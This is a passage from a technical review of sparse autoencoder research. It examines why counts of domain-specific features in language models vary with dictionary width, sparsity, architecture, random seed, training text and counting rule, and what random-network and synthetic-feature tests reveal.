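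The two groups overlapped somewhat. About 96% of the novel features reduced the error when added alone, but so did 32% of the reconstruction features. The similarity threshold also varies with the model. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) used 0.4 for Gemma-2-2B dictionaries in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Still, when they compared GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size, 94% of features had a match above 0.7, so training variation alone doesn't explain the 43%.

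Bussmann and Leask built a combined dictionary by going through successively wider dictionaries and adding only features whose similarity to every feature already collected was below 0.7. The combined dictionary had 1,425 features after the 1,536-wide dictionary and about 40,000 after the 49,152-wide one, so it grew 28-fold while width grew 32-fold. Taken at face value, this is close to the steady rate of discovery that the capacity-allocation model predicts when manifolds don't absorb the extra features.

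But it is weak evidence for that. A narrow feature can split from a broader one and still point far enough away from it to pass the 0.7 test. The procedure also doesn't compare features from the same dictionary, so several fragments of one concept can enter together. For example, Bussmann and Leask found that a weekday feature in the 768-wide dictionary had become separate features for Monday, Tuesday and so on in the 49,152-wide one.

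Wider dictionaries can also gain features by combining existing ones. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six features, with two active for a blue square. A larger one can use a feature for each of the nine combinations, with only one active at a time. The sparsity objective favours this second arrangement, although the nine features contain no more information than the six. With ten colours and ten shapes, the first arrangement would use 20 features and the second 100.

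To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE* to rebuild the direction of each feature in the 49,152-wide GPT-2 dictionary from about four of 2,304 components. It rebuilt the feature for Albert Einstein from components for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. To check whether these breakdowns made sense, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a feature's components and asked it to pick the feature's description from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The components also closely resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary with 3,072 features.

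The 2,304 components explained 55% of the variance in the feature directions. The large dictionary's separate features are therefore in large part recombinations of a far smaller set of components, but the other 45% of the variance could include new information. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary width gives a complete list of indivisible features, and recommend choosing the width to suit the task. They studied only two language models, and none of their dictionaries were as large as those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

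### Do wider dictionaries do better on interpretability tests?

A larger dictionary might still describe the model better, and it usually reconstructs the model's activations more accurately. Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error fell steadily as they added features. But the remaining error can be substantial even in a very large dictionary. When GPT-4 ran on the reconstructions from a 16-million-feature dictionary, its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of the compute.

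The same dictionary scores 98.2% on a more common measure, *loss recovered*:

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the language model's normal loss, $H^*$ is its loss with the SAE's reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ is its loss with the layer's activations set to zero. Zeroing a layer damages predictions so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries scored 91.5% with 768 features and 98.0% with 98,304, so a 128-fold increase added 6.5 percentage points.

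Lower error also can't show that a dictionary has found the right number of features. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct activations perfectly with one active feature per token, by having a separate feature for every possible vector. Such features would be useless for understanding the model.

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 dictionaries of seven types and scored them on eight tests. On Gemma-2-2B, they compared widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000. Wider dictionaries recovered more loss, and language models could generally describe their features more accurately. But absorption got worse with width, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of generality at once.

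Wider dictionaries of most types also did worse on spurious correlation removal. In this test, researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as a profession classifier on data in which gender predicts profession. They then switch off a few features connected with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that splitting explains the decline, because a concept spread over more features is harder to remove. The decline persisted when they switched off more features. However, they trained every width on the same amount of text, and Gao and colleagues found that wider dictionaries need more text to finish training, so the wide ones may have been undertrained.

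*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) casts doubt on the removal test. Chanin ran the test on artificial data with known features, and a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. When the test switched off 50 or more features, better dictionaries tended to score lower. The decline with width on this test is therefore poor evidence that wider dictionaries separate concepts less well. The paper did not cover absorption, which gets worse with width according to both *SAEBench* and the earlier study by Chanin and colleagues.

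*Sparse probing*, which tries to recognise a concept from one or a few features, comes closest to testing whether a dictionary has a feature for that concept, but its results show no clear benefit from width. Gao and colleagues found that their probe loss generally improved with width on GPT-2 Small, but called the measure "quite noisy". In *SAEBench*, scores for different widths fell within a narrow range. Leask and colleagues tested GPT-2 dictionaries on eight datasets and found that the effect of width was complex and varied by dataset.

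Some of this inconsistency may be noise. Chanin estimated that, with the original five *SAEBench* datasets and a single feature, two scores from single runs must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. A newer version with 113 datasets lowers that threshold to 0.004. It builds on *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which compared SAE-based classifiers with ordinary logistic regression. Chanin reports that logistic regression did better, including when training data were scarce or mislabeled and when the test data differed from the training data. A language model's activations can therefore contain usable information about a concept even when its dictionary has no good feature for it.

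## How sparsity, architecture, random seed, training text and counting rule change the count

Two researchers can train dictionaries of the same width on the same layer of the same model and still get different counts for a domain. They may choose a different sparsity, SAE architecture, random seed or training text, or use a different rule for deciding which features belong to the domain. As with width, differences caused by these choices can't reflect the language model's capability.

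### Sparsity

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0, the number of features active per token, has a correct value, and that an SAE with the wrong L0 learns the wrong features. Researchers usually treat L0 as a trade-off in which more active features give a better reconstruction and fewer give a simpler description.

They first tested this on artificial data with five known properties. Each was present in 40% of examples, so an example had two on average, and one of the five was positively correlated with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then started a second SAE from this correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The features for the other four properties each took on part of the first property's direction. When the correlations were negative, they took on a negative part instead. Similarly, a feature for French poetry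 in a language model could come to include a small negative part of the direction for Harry Potter.

The SAE's training objective rewards this mixing. In a larger test with 50 properties, 11 of them present on average, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary with the 50 correct directions, held to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. All of the trained SAE's features were mixtures. With an L0 of 18, which is too high, some features were mixtures but many were correct.

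Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a symptom of mixing instead. A feature that stands for one thing should overlap little with most activation vectors, while a mixture overlaps with many. In dictionaries with 32,768 features for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Across more than 100 classification tasks, features also recognised concepts best at an L0 of about 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most public dictionaries are too sparse, since many have an L0 below 100. Even 200 may not suit every feature, because at an L0 of 750 some features in a Gemma dictionary seemed to have become purer while others had become more mixed.

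Mixing could raise or lower a domain's feature count. A cooking feature that has mixed with some chemistry may fire on enough chemistry text to pass an activation contrast for chemistry, and a chemistry feature that has mixed with something else may no longer pass.

L0 can also change how many features are available to count. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK dictionaries with 8,192 features on Pythia-70m. The share of features that never fired was 0.17% with 64 features active per token, 1.4% with 128, and 69.3% with 256. The number of live features fell from about 8,180 at 64 to about 2,500 at 256. A setting of 256 is extreme for this model, whose activation vectors have only 512 numbers, so the drop may be much smaller in ordinary dictionaries.

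### Architecture

The type of SAE can change the count severalfold. In Hoang and colleagues' city-country task, a ReLU dictionary gave a count of 12,900, a TopK dictionary gave 2,828 and a Matryoshka dictionary gave 3,654, all with the same width and layer.

They also counted features for four tasks that depend on information in the prompt. In one, the prompt gives invented rules such as "every storpist is a stopin", and the model has to apply them to a new name. They counted a feature if it was active on the last token of at least 90% of a task's examples and was similarly consistent within most groups of related prompts.

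| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the word that followed a sequence | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Giving the label for a set of trigger words | 25 | 9 | 14 |
| Translating words | 27 | 14 | 16 |
| Applying invented rules | 78 | 22 | 20 |

The largest set of features for the invented rules affected the answers least. Hoang and colleagues used only examples that the model had answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. It fell to 71% when they switched off the 78 ReLU features, to 47% for the 22 TopK features and to 18% for the 20 Matryoshka features. Switching off equally large sets of similarly active features left accuracy above 90% on average.

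They conclude that the number of selected features does not measure how well a dictionary captures a task. They add that raw counts are hard to compare between architectures, which also differ in sparsity and patterns of activity. So some of the gap between 12,900 and 2,828 may come from a difference in sparsity (L0).

The order of the four tasks is the same in all three dictionaries, with copying lowest and invented rules highest. The highest count is about 16 times the lowest in the ReLU dictionary, but only four or five times the lowest in the other two. The differences in count can't reflect accuracy on the examples, because the model got all of them right.

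### Random seed

An SAE starts training with random weights generated from a number called a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired each feature with one in the other SAE so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They called a feature shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both matched to the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

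Dictionaries trained with different random seeds shared only 42% of their features for Pythia-160M, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, where each dictionary had 131,000 features. Across nine seeds for Pythia-160M, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight dictionaries.

Many unshared features still had clear meanings. Paulo and Belrose give three examples connected with legal text, including a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. These features' partners in the other dictionary had labels about punctuation, connecting words or parts of words. A search of the labels for legal terms would find the three features but not their partners. Paulo and Belrose deliberately chose striking examples by looking for pairs with one good label and one poor one.

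A low match rate does not show how much a domain's total varies. Two dictionaries could each have 100 law features but share only 30 of them. Combined, they would have 170. To measure a total's stability, a researcher would have to apply one counting rule to dictionaries trained with many different seeds and report the spread.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. About 52% of features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were unstable, meaning that they reappeared in at most 5%. Switching off unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than switching off a quarter as many stable ones. With more training, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after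 10 billion tokens.

Unstable features from different dictionaries covered much the same region of the activation space but divided it differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs reliably found the other 80, but features for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. An SAE can describe a plane with many different sets of directions, so unstable features can come from real structure in the model, but the number of features in such a region partly depends on how the SAE happened to divide it.

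Stability also depends on sparsity and architecture. In TopK dictionaries, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable features rose from 5% to 12% as the number of active features per token rose from 32 to 80. A ReLU dictionary averaging 62 active features per token had almost no unstable features, but it explained 83% of the variance in activations, compared with 89% for a TopK dictionary with 64. Lim and colleagues trained with three seeds and called a feature stable if it had a match in both of the other dictionaries. With 64 active features per token, 64% of features were stable, compared with 56% at 128 and only 3% at 256. Dead features explain part of the drop at 256, but even among live features only about 16% were stable.

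Features that recur across seeds are not necessarily correct. Lowering L0 makes features more likely to recur, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that too low an L0 turns them into mixtures of correlated features. The correlations come from the data and are the same for every seed, so different runs could learn the same mixtures.

Lim and colleagues found a way to judge which features will recur that takes less compute than training dozens of dictionaries. Six statistics from a single run distinguished stable from unstable features with a score of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction lay to those of its ten nearest neighbours. Features in crowded regions were more likely to recur, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

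All of these seed studies kept the training data in the same order. Lim and colleagues point out that this probably makes features easier to match, so laboratories working independently may agree less.

### Amount of training data

A dictionary's features can keep changing long after its reconstruction is good. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million, using the same strict matching rule as Paulo and Belrose. For BatchTopK, a version of TopK that lets the number of active features vary between tokens, the share of features with a match rose from 2% to 17% and then 29% on Gemma-2-2B. For ReLU dictionaries, it rose from 28% to 41% and then 47%.

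Reconstruction quality was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens. Stopping training at that point would produce a dictionary that performs well on standard tests, but most of its features would not closely match those from a longer run.

### Training text

Under Templeton and colleagues' frequency rule, a dictionary with $F$ live features includes a concept if it is mentioned at least about once per $F$ tokens. If the rule depends on frequency in the dictionary's training text, changing the text changes which concepts get features. Suppose a disease comes up once in 10 million tokens of web text but once in 100,000 tokens of medical text. A dictionary trained on web text would need about 10 million live features to include it, while one trained on medical text would need only about 100,000.

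In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a model had an ability but its dictionary had no good feature for it. Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat can refuse harmful requests, and earlier research had identified a direction in activations that controls refusal. A dictionary trained on web text could not rebuild this direction from a few interpretable features. One trained on chat data did better, and its features were also more useful for changing the model's behaviour.

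General dictionaries also miss much of what a model represents in specialised text. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) kept a general dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B unchanged and trained 1,024 extra features on the part of chemistry text that the dictionary failed to reconstruct. This raised the share of variance explained on chemistry text from 57% to 72%. The same method raised it from 46% to 73% on Russian text and from 69% to 77% on United Nations debates, while results on general text barely changed. The language model stayed the same, but the count of its chemistry features rose by up to 1,024, a number the researchers chose.

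The training text also affects how many features reappear when the seed changes. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of dictionaries with different seeds on several kinds of text. For Pythia-2.8B, the two dictionaries shared 29% of their features when trained on text the model had generated, and 13% when trained on FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers. Cho and colleagues attribute the difference to FLAN being unfamiliar to Pythia, which had no instruction training. But the model's own text had no such advantage over ordinary web text. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the dictionaries shared between 9% and 11% of their features for all three texts tried.

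### Can a modest dictionary learn everything in one domain?

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) conclude in *Resurrecting the Salmon* that a specialised dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires. They trained SAEs for two Gemma-2 models on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, and compared them with Gemma Scope, Google's public set of general dictionaries. The medical dictionaries explained about 15–20% more variance and had features for specific subjects such as infectious mononucleosis. A linear formula could predict less of their remaining error from the activations, which suggests that they were missing fewer features.

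The frequency rule makes part of this plausible, since medical concepts are far more common in medical text. But a good reconstruction does not prove that the list is complete, because a dictionary can represent a concept by combining broader features, as in Templeton and colleagues' New York City example. A stronger test would be to list the diseases and drugs that the model knows and check each for a feature.

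The evidence on splitting is a greater difficulty, because it suggests that there may be no fixed set of features for a dictionary to complete. Wider dictionaries keep dividing and recombining concepts that narrower ones already represent, and Leask and colleagues found no width at which the set of features stopped changing. Narrow training text could even encourage splitting, since it leaves a dictionary fewer new concepts to represent with its remaining features. O'Neill and colleagues' dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B ranged from about 16,000 to 1 million features. If 16,000 are enough for medicine, most features in the largest dictionary are surplus, and a count from it would greatly overstate what the domain requires.

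The training data raise further doubts. About 94% of the examples came from one collection of medical entrance-exam questions, a narrow sample of medicine. The amount of text was also close to the 50 million tokens at which Ghosh and colleagues found that most features did not strictly match those of a longer run. That result may not apply exactly, because O'Neill and colleagues used a different architecture and more uniform text. Their evidence does support the more modest conclusion that, at a given width, training on medical text gives a more detailed description of the model's activity on medical text.

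### The counting rule

A stricter test for including features can change the ratio between two finished dictionaries' counts as well as the counts themselves. Hoang and colleagues' eight-context requirement cut the city-country count by 40% for ReLU, 59% for TopK and 52% for Matryoshka. The ReLU dictionary had 4.6 times as many city-country features as the TopK one before this requirement and 6.6 times as many after it.

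Excluding features that rarely fire particularly affects rare subjects. For their stability predictions, Lim and colleagues used only features that fired at least 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, or about once every 13,000 tokens. This cutoff makes the feature statistics more reliable, but in a domain count it would remove features for many individual diseases or chemical compounds. In the dictionary with 256 active features per token, it removed about 30% of the features that had fired at least once.

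A rule for choosing features to steer a model can be a poor way to count them. In *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering*, Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2025) looked for features that would push a model's output towards medicine, finance or law. They compared each feature's average activity on domain text with its activity on 200 general passages, and excluded features that fired on fewer than 20 of those passages. This protects against unreliable estimates, but it would exclude some of the most specialised medical features, because a feature that fires only on one disease would rarely fire on 20 of 200 general passages.

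The size of the text sample matters too. If a feature has density $d$ and fires independently on each token, the chance that it fires at least once in $n$ tokens is

$$1-(1-d)^n \approx 1-e^{-dn}.$$

A feature that fires once per 10 million tokens on average has a 63% chance of appearing in a sample of 10 million, so more than a third of such features would look dead. A single activation is also weak evidence that a feature belongs to a domain. In a dictionary with 65,536 features and an L0 of 50, the features fire on an average of about 0.076% of tokens. A feature that fires this often is almost certain to fire at least once in 10,000 tokens on any subject, unless it is specific to something else.

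Machine-written labels add further errors. Ghosh and colleagues describe a feature in the 5-million-token dictionary whose label was about medical topics, particularly cancer and other diseases. Its closest match in the 500-million-token dictionary was labelled as being about mathematical expressions and code. The two directions were only moderately similar, so these may be different features. Even so, anyone tracking the feature by its closest match would record it as moving from medicine to mathematics.

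Some features don't fit any single label. Joshi and colleagues show one from a dictionary for GPT-2 that fired on fish-spawning areas, transmission lines and alimony payments. An analyst could count it as a law feature because of the alimony payments.

Small error rates matter because most features in a large dictionary have nothing to do with any one domain. Suppose that $N$ of a dictionary's $F$ features really belong to chemistry, that the rule finds a share $r$ of them, and that it wrongly accepts a share $q$ of the rest. The expected count is

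$$N_{\text{counted}} = rN + q(F-N).$$

With $F = 65{,}536$, $N = 200$, $r = 0.8$ and $q = 0.005$, the count is about 487, of which only 160 are correct. If another dictionary of the same size had 400 true chemistry features, twice as many, its count would be about 646, which is only a third higher.

### Which comparisons survive

The table below gives the main effects. Some are changes in the feature count and others are changes in how many features match between dictionaries, so they can't be ranked by size.

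| Choice | Comparison | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | L0 below about 200, two small models | More signs of mixed features | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso |
| Sparsity | 64 or 256 active features per token | 99.8% or 30.7% of features live | Lim and colleagues |
| Sparsity | 64, 128 or 256 active features per token | 64%, 56% or 3% of features stable | Lim and colleagues |
| Architecture | ReLU, TopK or Matryoshka, city-country task | 12,900, 2,828 or 3,654 features | Hoang and colleagues |
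| Architecture | ReLU, TopK or Matryoshka, invented rules | 78, 22 or 20 features | Hoang and colleagues |
| Seed | Two seeds, Llama 3 8B | 30% of features shared | Paulo and Belrose |
| Amount of data | 5 or 50 million tokens, BatchTopK | 2% or 29% match a 500-million-token reference | Ghosh and colleagues |
| Training text | Model's own text or instructions, Pythia-2.8B | 29% or 13% of features shared between seeds | Cho and colleagues |
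| Training text | 1,024 extra features trained on chemistry | Variance explained there rises from 57% to 72% | Koriagin and colleagues |
| Counting rule | Active in at least eight contexts | Counts fall by 40–59% | Hoang and colleagues |
| Counting rule | At least 100 firings instead of one, with 256 active features | Eligible features fall by 30% | Lim and colleagues |

An absolute count, such as "this model has 300 chemistry features", is unreliable even when every choice is fixed. Another reasonable set of choices could give 100 or 1,000, and nothing in the count shows which is right.

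Counts for two domains are easier to compare when they come from the same dictionary, because the layer, width, sparsity and seed are the same. But the domains may still differ in how common they are in the training text and in how accurately the counting rule identifies their features. A researcher can at least check whether the domains rank in the same order by feature count across several seeds and architectures, as Hoang and colleagues' four prompt-based tasks did.

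A researcher comparing two models of different sizes can match the dictionaries' widths or their ratios of width to activation dimension, but not both. An L0 that is right for one model may be too low for the other. The comparison is more convincing if the same model has the higher feature count across a range of widths and sparsities.

The cleanest comparison is between two versions of one model, such as before and after further training. Their activation vectors have the same length, so a researcher can use the same settings, text and counting rule for both and train several seeds for each. If the counts differ by more than the usual variation between seeds, the model's activations have probably changed. A researcher would need a separate test to find out whether its performance in the domain has also changed.

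## Tests on untrained networks and on networks whose features are known

A comparison between two versions of a model is easiest to interpret when one has no capability. A language model with random weights can't do chemistry, write Portuguese or play chess, so if a feature count measures capability, it should be close to zero for that model.

### Networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran this check on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions. The first was the model before training. For the second, they replaced every weight with noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. For the third, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens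 at the model's input. As a control, they ran the trained model with fresh noise in place of each embedding, so a token had a different vector every time it appeared.

They trained TopK dictionaries on every version, with 32 active features per token and 64 times as many features as the activation vector has dimensions, or about 262,000 for the largest model. They sampled 100 features from each dictionary and had Llama 3.1 70B describe them. They then showed Llama passages with some tokens marked and asked it to judge from the description whether the feature fired on those tokens.

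On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained model, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction quality was also broadly similar for the random and trained versions. The gap in scores was wider in small models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores differ between trained and random one-layer networks. For Pythia-160M, the results barely changed when Heap and colleagues varied the dictionary's width from 16 to 128 times the length of the activation vector.

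The result on width is a serious problem for any feature count based on interpretability scores. If the same share of features passes the threshold at every width, the number that pass grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary, even when the network has learned nothing. For example, if 80% passed, the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model would have about 210,000 interpretable features.

Sorting the features by subject doesn't remove the problem. One feature in the untrained Pythia-6.9B fired on the word "papers", and one of the passages where it fired most strongly was about abrasive papers. Its description mentions academic papers and court documents, so a keyword search for "court" would count it as a law feature.

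One measure did separate trained from random networks. Heap and colleagues took the passages that activated a feature most and calculated the share $q_v$ of its total activity that fell on each distinct token $v$. The entropy of these shares,

$$H = -\sum_v q_v \log q_v,$$

is zero for a feature that fires on a single token and grows as the activity spreads over more of them. In trained models, entropy rose from early to late layers. In the random versions it generally stayed low, because most features fired on one token or a few.

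The control also had high-entropy features, so high entropy alone is not a sign of learning. But some features in the trained models combined high entropy with a high interpretability score, meaning that they fired on many different tokens and a single description fitted them all. In the random versions, features that fired on more kinds of token tended to have worse descriptions. A count of features that are high on both measures should therefore be much lower for a random network. It would also leave out some features that reflect real knowledge, such as one that fires only on the name of a chemical element.

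Heap and colleagues suggest that the features in random networks may come from the text. Suppose that a token's input vector is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ lists the few properties that are present, the columns of $D$ are their directions and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. A random layer that multiplies this vector by a matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon.$$

The properties in $z$ are still present and sparse, but in new directions, so an SAE can find them. In toy experiments, random networks also seemed to make their inputs sparser. The paper leaves open which effect matters more in transformers.

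This is a good defence of SAEs, because a random network passes on information about which word it received, and the dictionary describes that information correctly. Heap and colleagues also say they are not claiming that SAEs miss what training adds. But the defence doesn't support using feature counts to measure capability, because a count of chemistry features in a random network would depend on the chemistry words in the text.

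### Dictionaries that are partly random

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and made part of the dictionary random instead. Most of their results come from Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of 73,728 features. They tested three handicapped versions:

- With a *frozen decoder*, the features' directions stay at their random starting values, and the SAE learns only when each feature should fire.
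- With a *frozen encoder*, the weights that decide when a feature fires stay random, apart from its threshold, and the SAE learns the directions.
- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.

The table gives results for BatchTopK dictionaries with an L0 of 160. Concept recognition is the accuracy of sparse probing with the single best feature, where 0.5 is chance. Causal editing measures whether changing feature values can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language its people speak.

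| Dictionary | Variance explained | Concept recognition | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Interpretability scores averaged 0.90 for the fully trained dictionary and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

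Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random baselines match trained SAEs, which slightly overstates how well the baselines did. Their main figures use the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline matches the trained SAEs on all of them. In their significance tests, the trained SAEs outperformed the baselines in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for concept recognition and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

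The soft-frozen dictionary is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can have $1 - 0.8^2 = 36\%$ of its squared length from training. The stricter versions are more convincing. When the researchers raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which leaves only about 10% for training, causal editing fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and concept recognition from 0.66 to 0.64.

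For concept recognition, they suspect that much of the performance comes from the dictionary's size alone, since some of tens of thousands of features will match almost any concept by chance. Such chance matches would also inflate a count of features for a domain. To estimate by how much, a researcher could apply the same counting rule to a dictionary with a frozen encoder and see how many "chemistry features" turn up. If the trained dictionary had 500 and the frozen one 350, most of the 500 would be weak evidence of what the SAE had learned. Neither this study nor the one on untrained transformers counted features by domain, so nobody knows how large that baseline is.

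### Chess and Othello

In board games, researchers can list many of the features that a good dictionary should contain. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues did this in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) for two small language models, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. The models receive only the list of moves, but simple classifiers called linear probes can recover piece positions from their activations almost perfectly.

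The researchers trained more than 500 dictionaries for each game. Their list for chess had 768 properties, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares, to which they added strategic properties, such as whether there is a pin (a piece that can't move without exposing its king). The list for Othello had 128 properties.

They scored the dictionaries in two ways. *Coverage* treats each feature as a yes-or-no detector, which is "on" when its activity exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum. For each property $g$ in the list $\mathcal{G}$, they found the feature with the best F1 score, and then averaged these scores:

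$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\ \max_{t}\ \max_{i}\ F_1(f_i, t;\, g).$$

*Board reconstruction* can use several features to identify one property. Using 1,000 games, the researchers found every feature that, when on, correctly indicated some property at least 95% of the time. On another 1,000 games, they predicted that a property was present whenever any of its features was on, and compared the predicted board with the real one.

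Suppose a feature fires only when there is a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3, and this covers 30% of the positions with a pawn on e4. As a detector for the pawn it is always right but misses 70% of cases, so its F1 score is only 0.46. It lowers reconstruction much less, because other features can cover the remaining positions. This is why reconstruction scores for piece positions are much higher than coverage:

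| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best SAE, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Best SAE, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Here the random network clearly fails, unlike in the language experiments. This is probably because much of a word's meaning can be read from the word itself, whereas a model has to work out a knight's position from all the moves so far. Random networks do well in chess too when the text makes the answer easy to guess. The best feature for whether the player still has a queen scored 0.93 in the random network and 0.96 in the trained one, because queens tend to be captured as games go on and the move number is in the text. For whether the player is in check, the scores were 0.13 and 1.00.

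The list of properties can hide or exaggerate this effect. Karvonen and colleagues left pieces on their starting squares out of their list. When they included them, the board reconstruction score for the chess model's first layer, which contains very little information about the board, rose from 0.01 to 0.52.

Coverage and reconstruction both improved when the dictionary had 8,192 features instead of 4,096, although the usual measures of sparsity and reconstruction quality hardly distinguished the two widths. The rise in coverage is better evidence of discovery than a rise in feature count, because coverage uses only the best feature for each property. Duplicates can't raise it, and splitting can lower it. If two features each caught half of the positions with a knight on f3 and no others, each would have an F1 score of 0.67. But these were only two widths, and coverage can't register features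 for properties the researchers didn't list.

The Othello model was trained on random moves, so it had no strategy to learn, yet its dictionaries scored higher than the chess model's on both measures. Good coverage of the board therefore shows that a model keeps track of the game, which it can do without playing well. The chess model chose a legal move 99.8% of the time, but the study did not measure how good its moves were.

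The dictionaries did worse on the strategic properties, which would be more relevant. The best features for forks (attacks on two pieces at once) and pins had F1 scores of 0.38 and 0.33. Linear probes reached only 0.68 and 0.67, so the model may not represent these properties as single directions. Testing whether models that play better have better coverage would require more than one trained chess model.

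### Synthetic data with planted features

Researchers can also make up the activations. They choose a set of directions to serve as the features, add together a few chosen at random for each example, and train an SAE on the sums. They can then check how many of the original features the SAE has recovered.

SAEs can do very well in small tests. Heap and colleagues planted 512 features in 256 dimensions and found a range of sparsity penalties in which SAEs recovered almost all of them, if the dictionary was wide enough. In the 50-property test from *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recovered every property when the SAE's L0 matched the true value of 11.

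Results are much less consistent when there are far more features than dimensions, as there probably are in language models. Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active in each example, and gave every SAE the correct width and L0. They counted a feature as recovered if some dictionary feature had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When all the planted features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, a close variant, recovered only three features. Both dictionaries had 3,200 features, and BatchTopK's still explained about 67% of the variance.

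In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7–9%, with nearly all the recovered features among the most common. If recovery followed frequency exactly, the cutoff for recovery would be about one example in 1,100 for TopK and one in 35 for the others. Under the $1/F$ rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, it would be one in 3,200. The measurements aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the cutoff depends on how well training works as well as on dictionary width. Two dictionaries of the same size could therefore contain very different numbers of features for a rare subject.

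Recovery also seems to depend on how many features are active at once. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that SAEs generally fail to recover all the planted features unless those features are extremely sparse. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports a new training algorithm that recovered nearly all of 4,096 features in 128 dimensions, but each example contained only three features.

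The most realistic of these benchmarks is *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Their frequencies follow a power law, some tend to occur together, and two thirds belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature ("golden retriever") can be present only if a general one ("dog") is. The recommended SAE is deliberately too small, with 4,096 features, because SAEs for real language models are probably too small as well.

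At that width an SAE can give separate features to at most a quarter of what is there, and some of its 4,096 may be duplicates. To detect these, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match each dictionary feature $j$ to the most similar planted feature $i^*(j)$ and calculate

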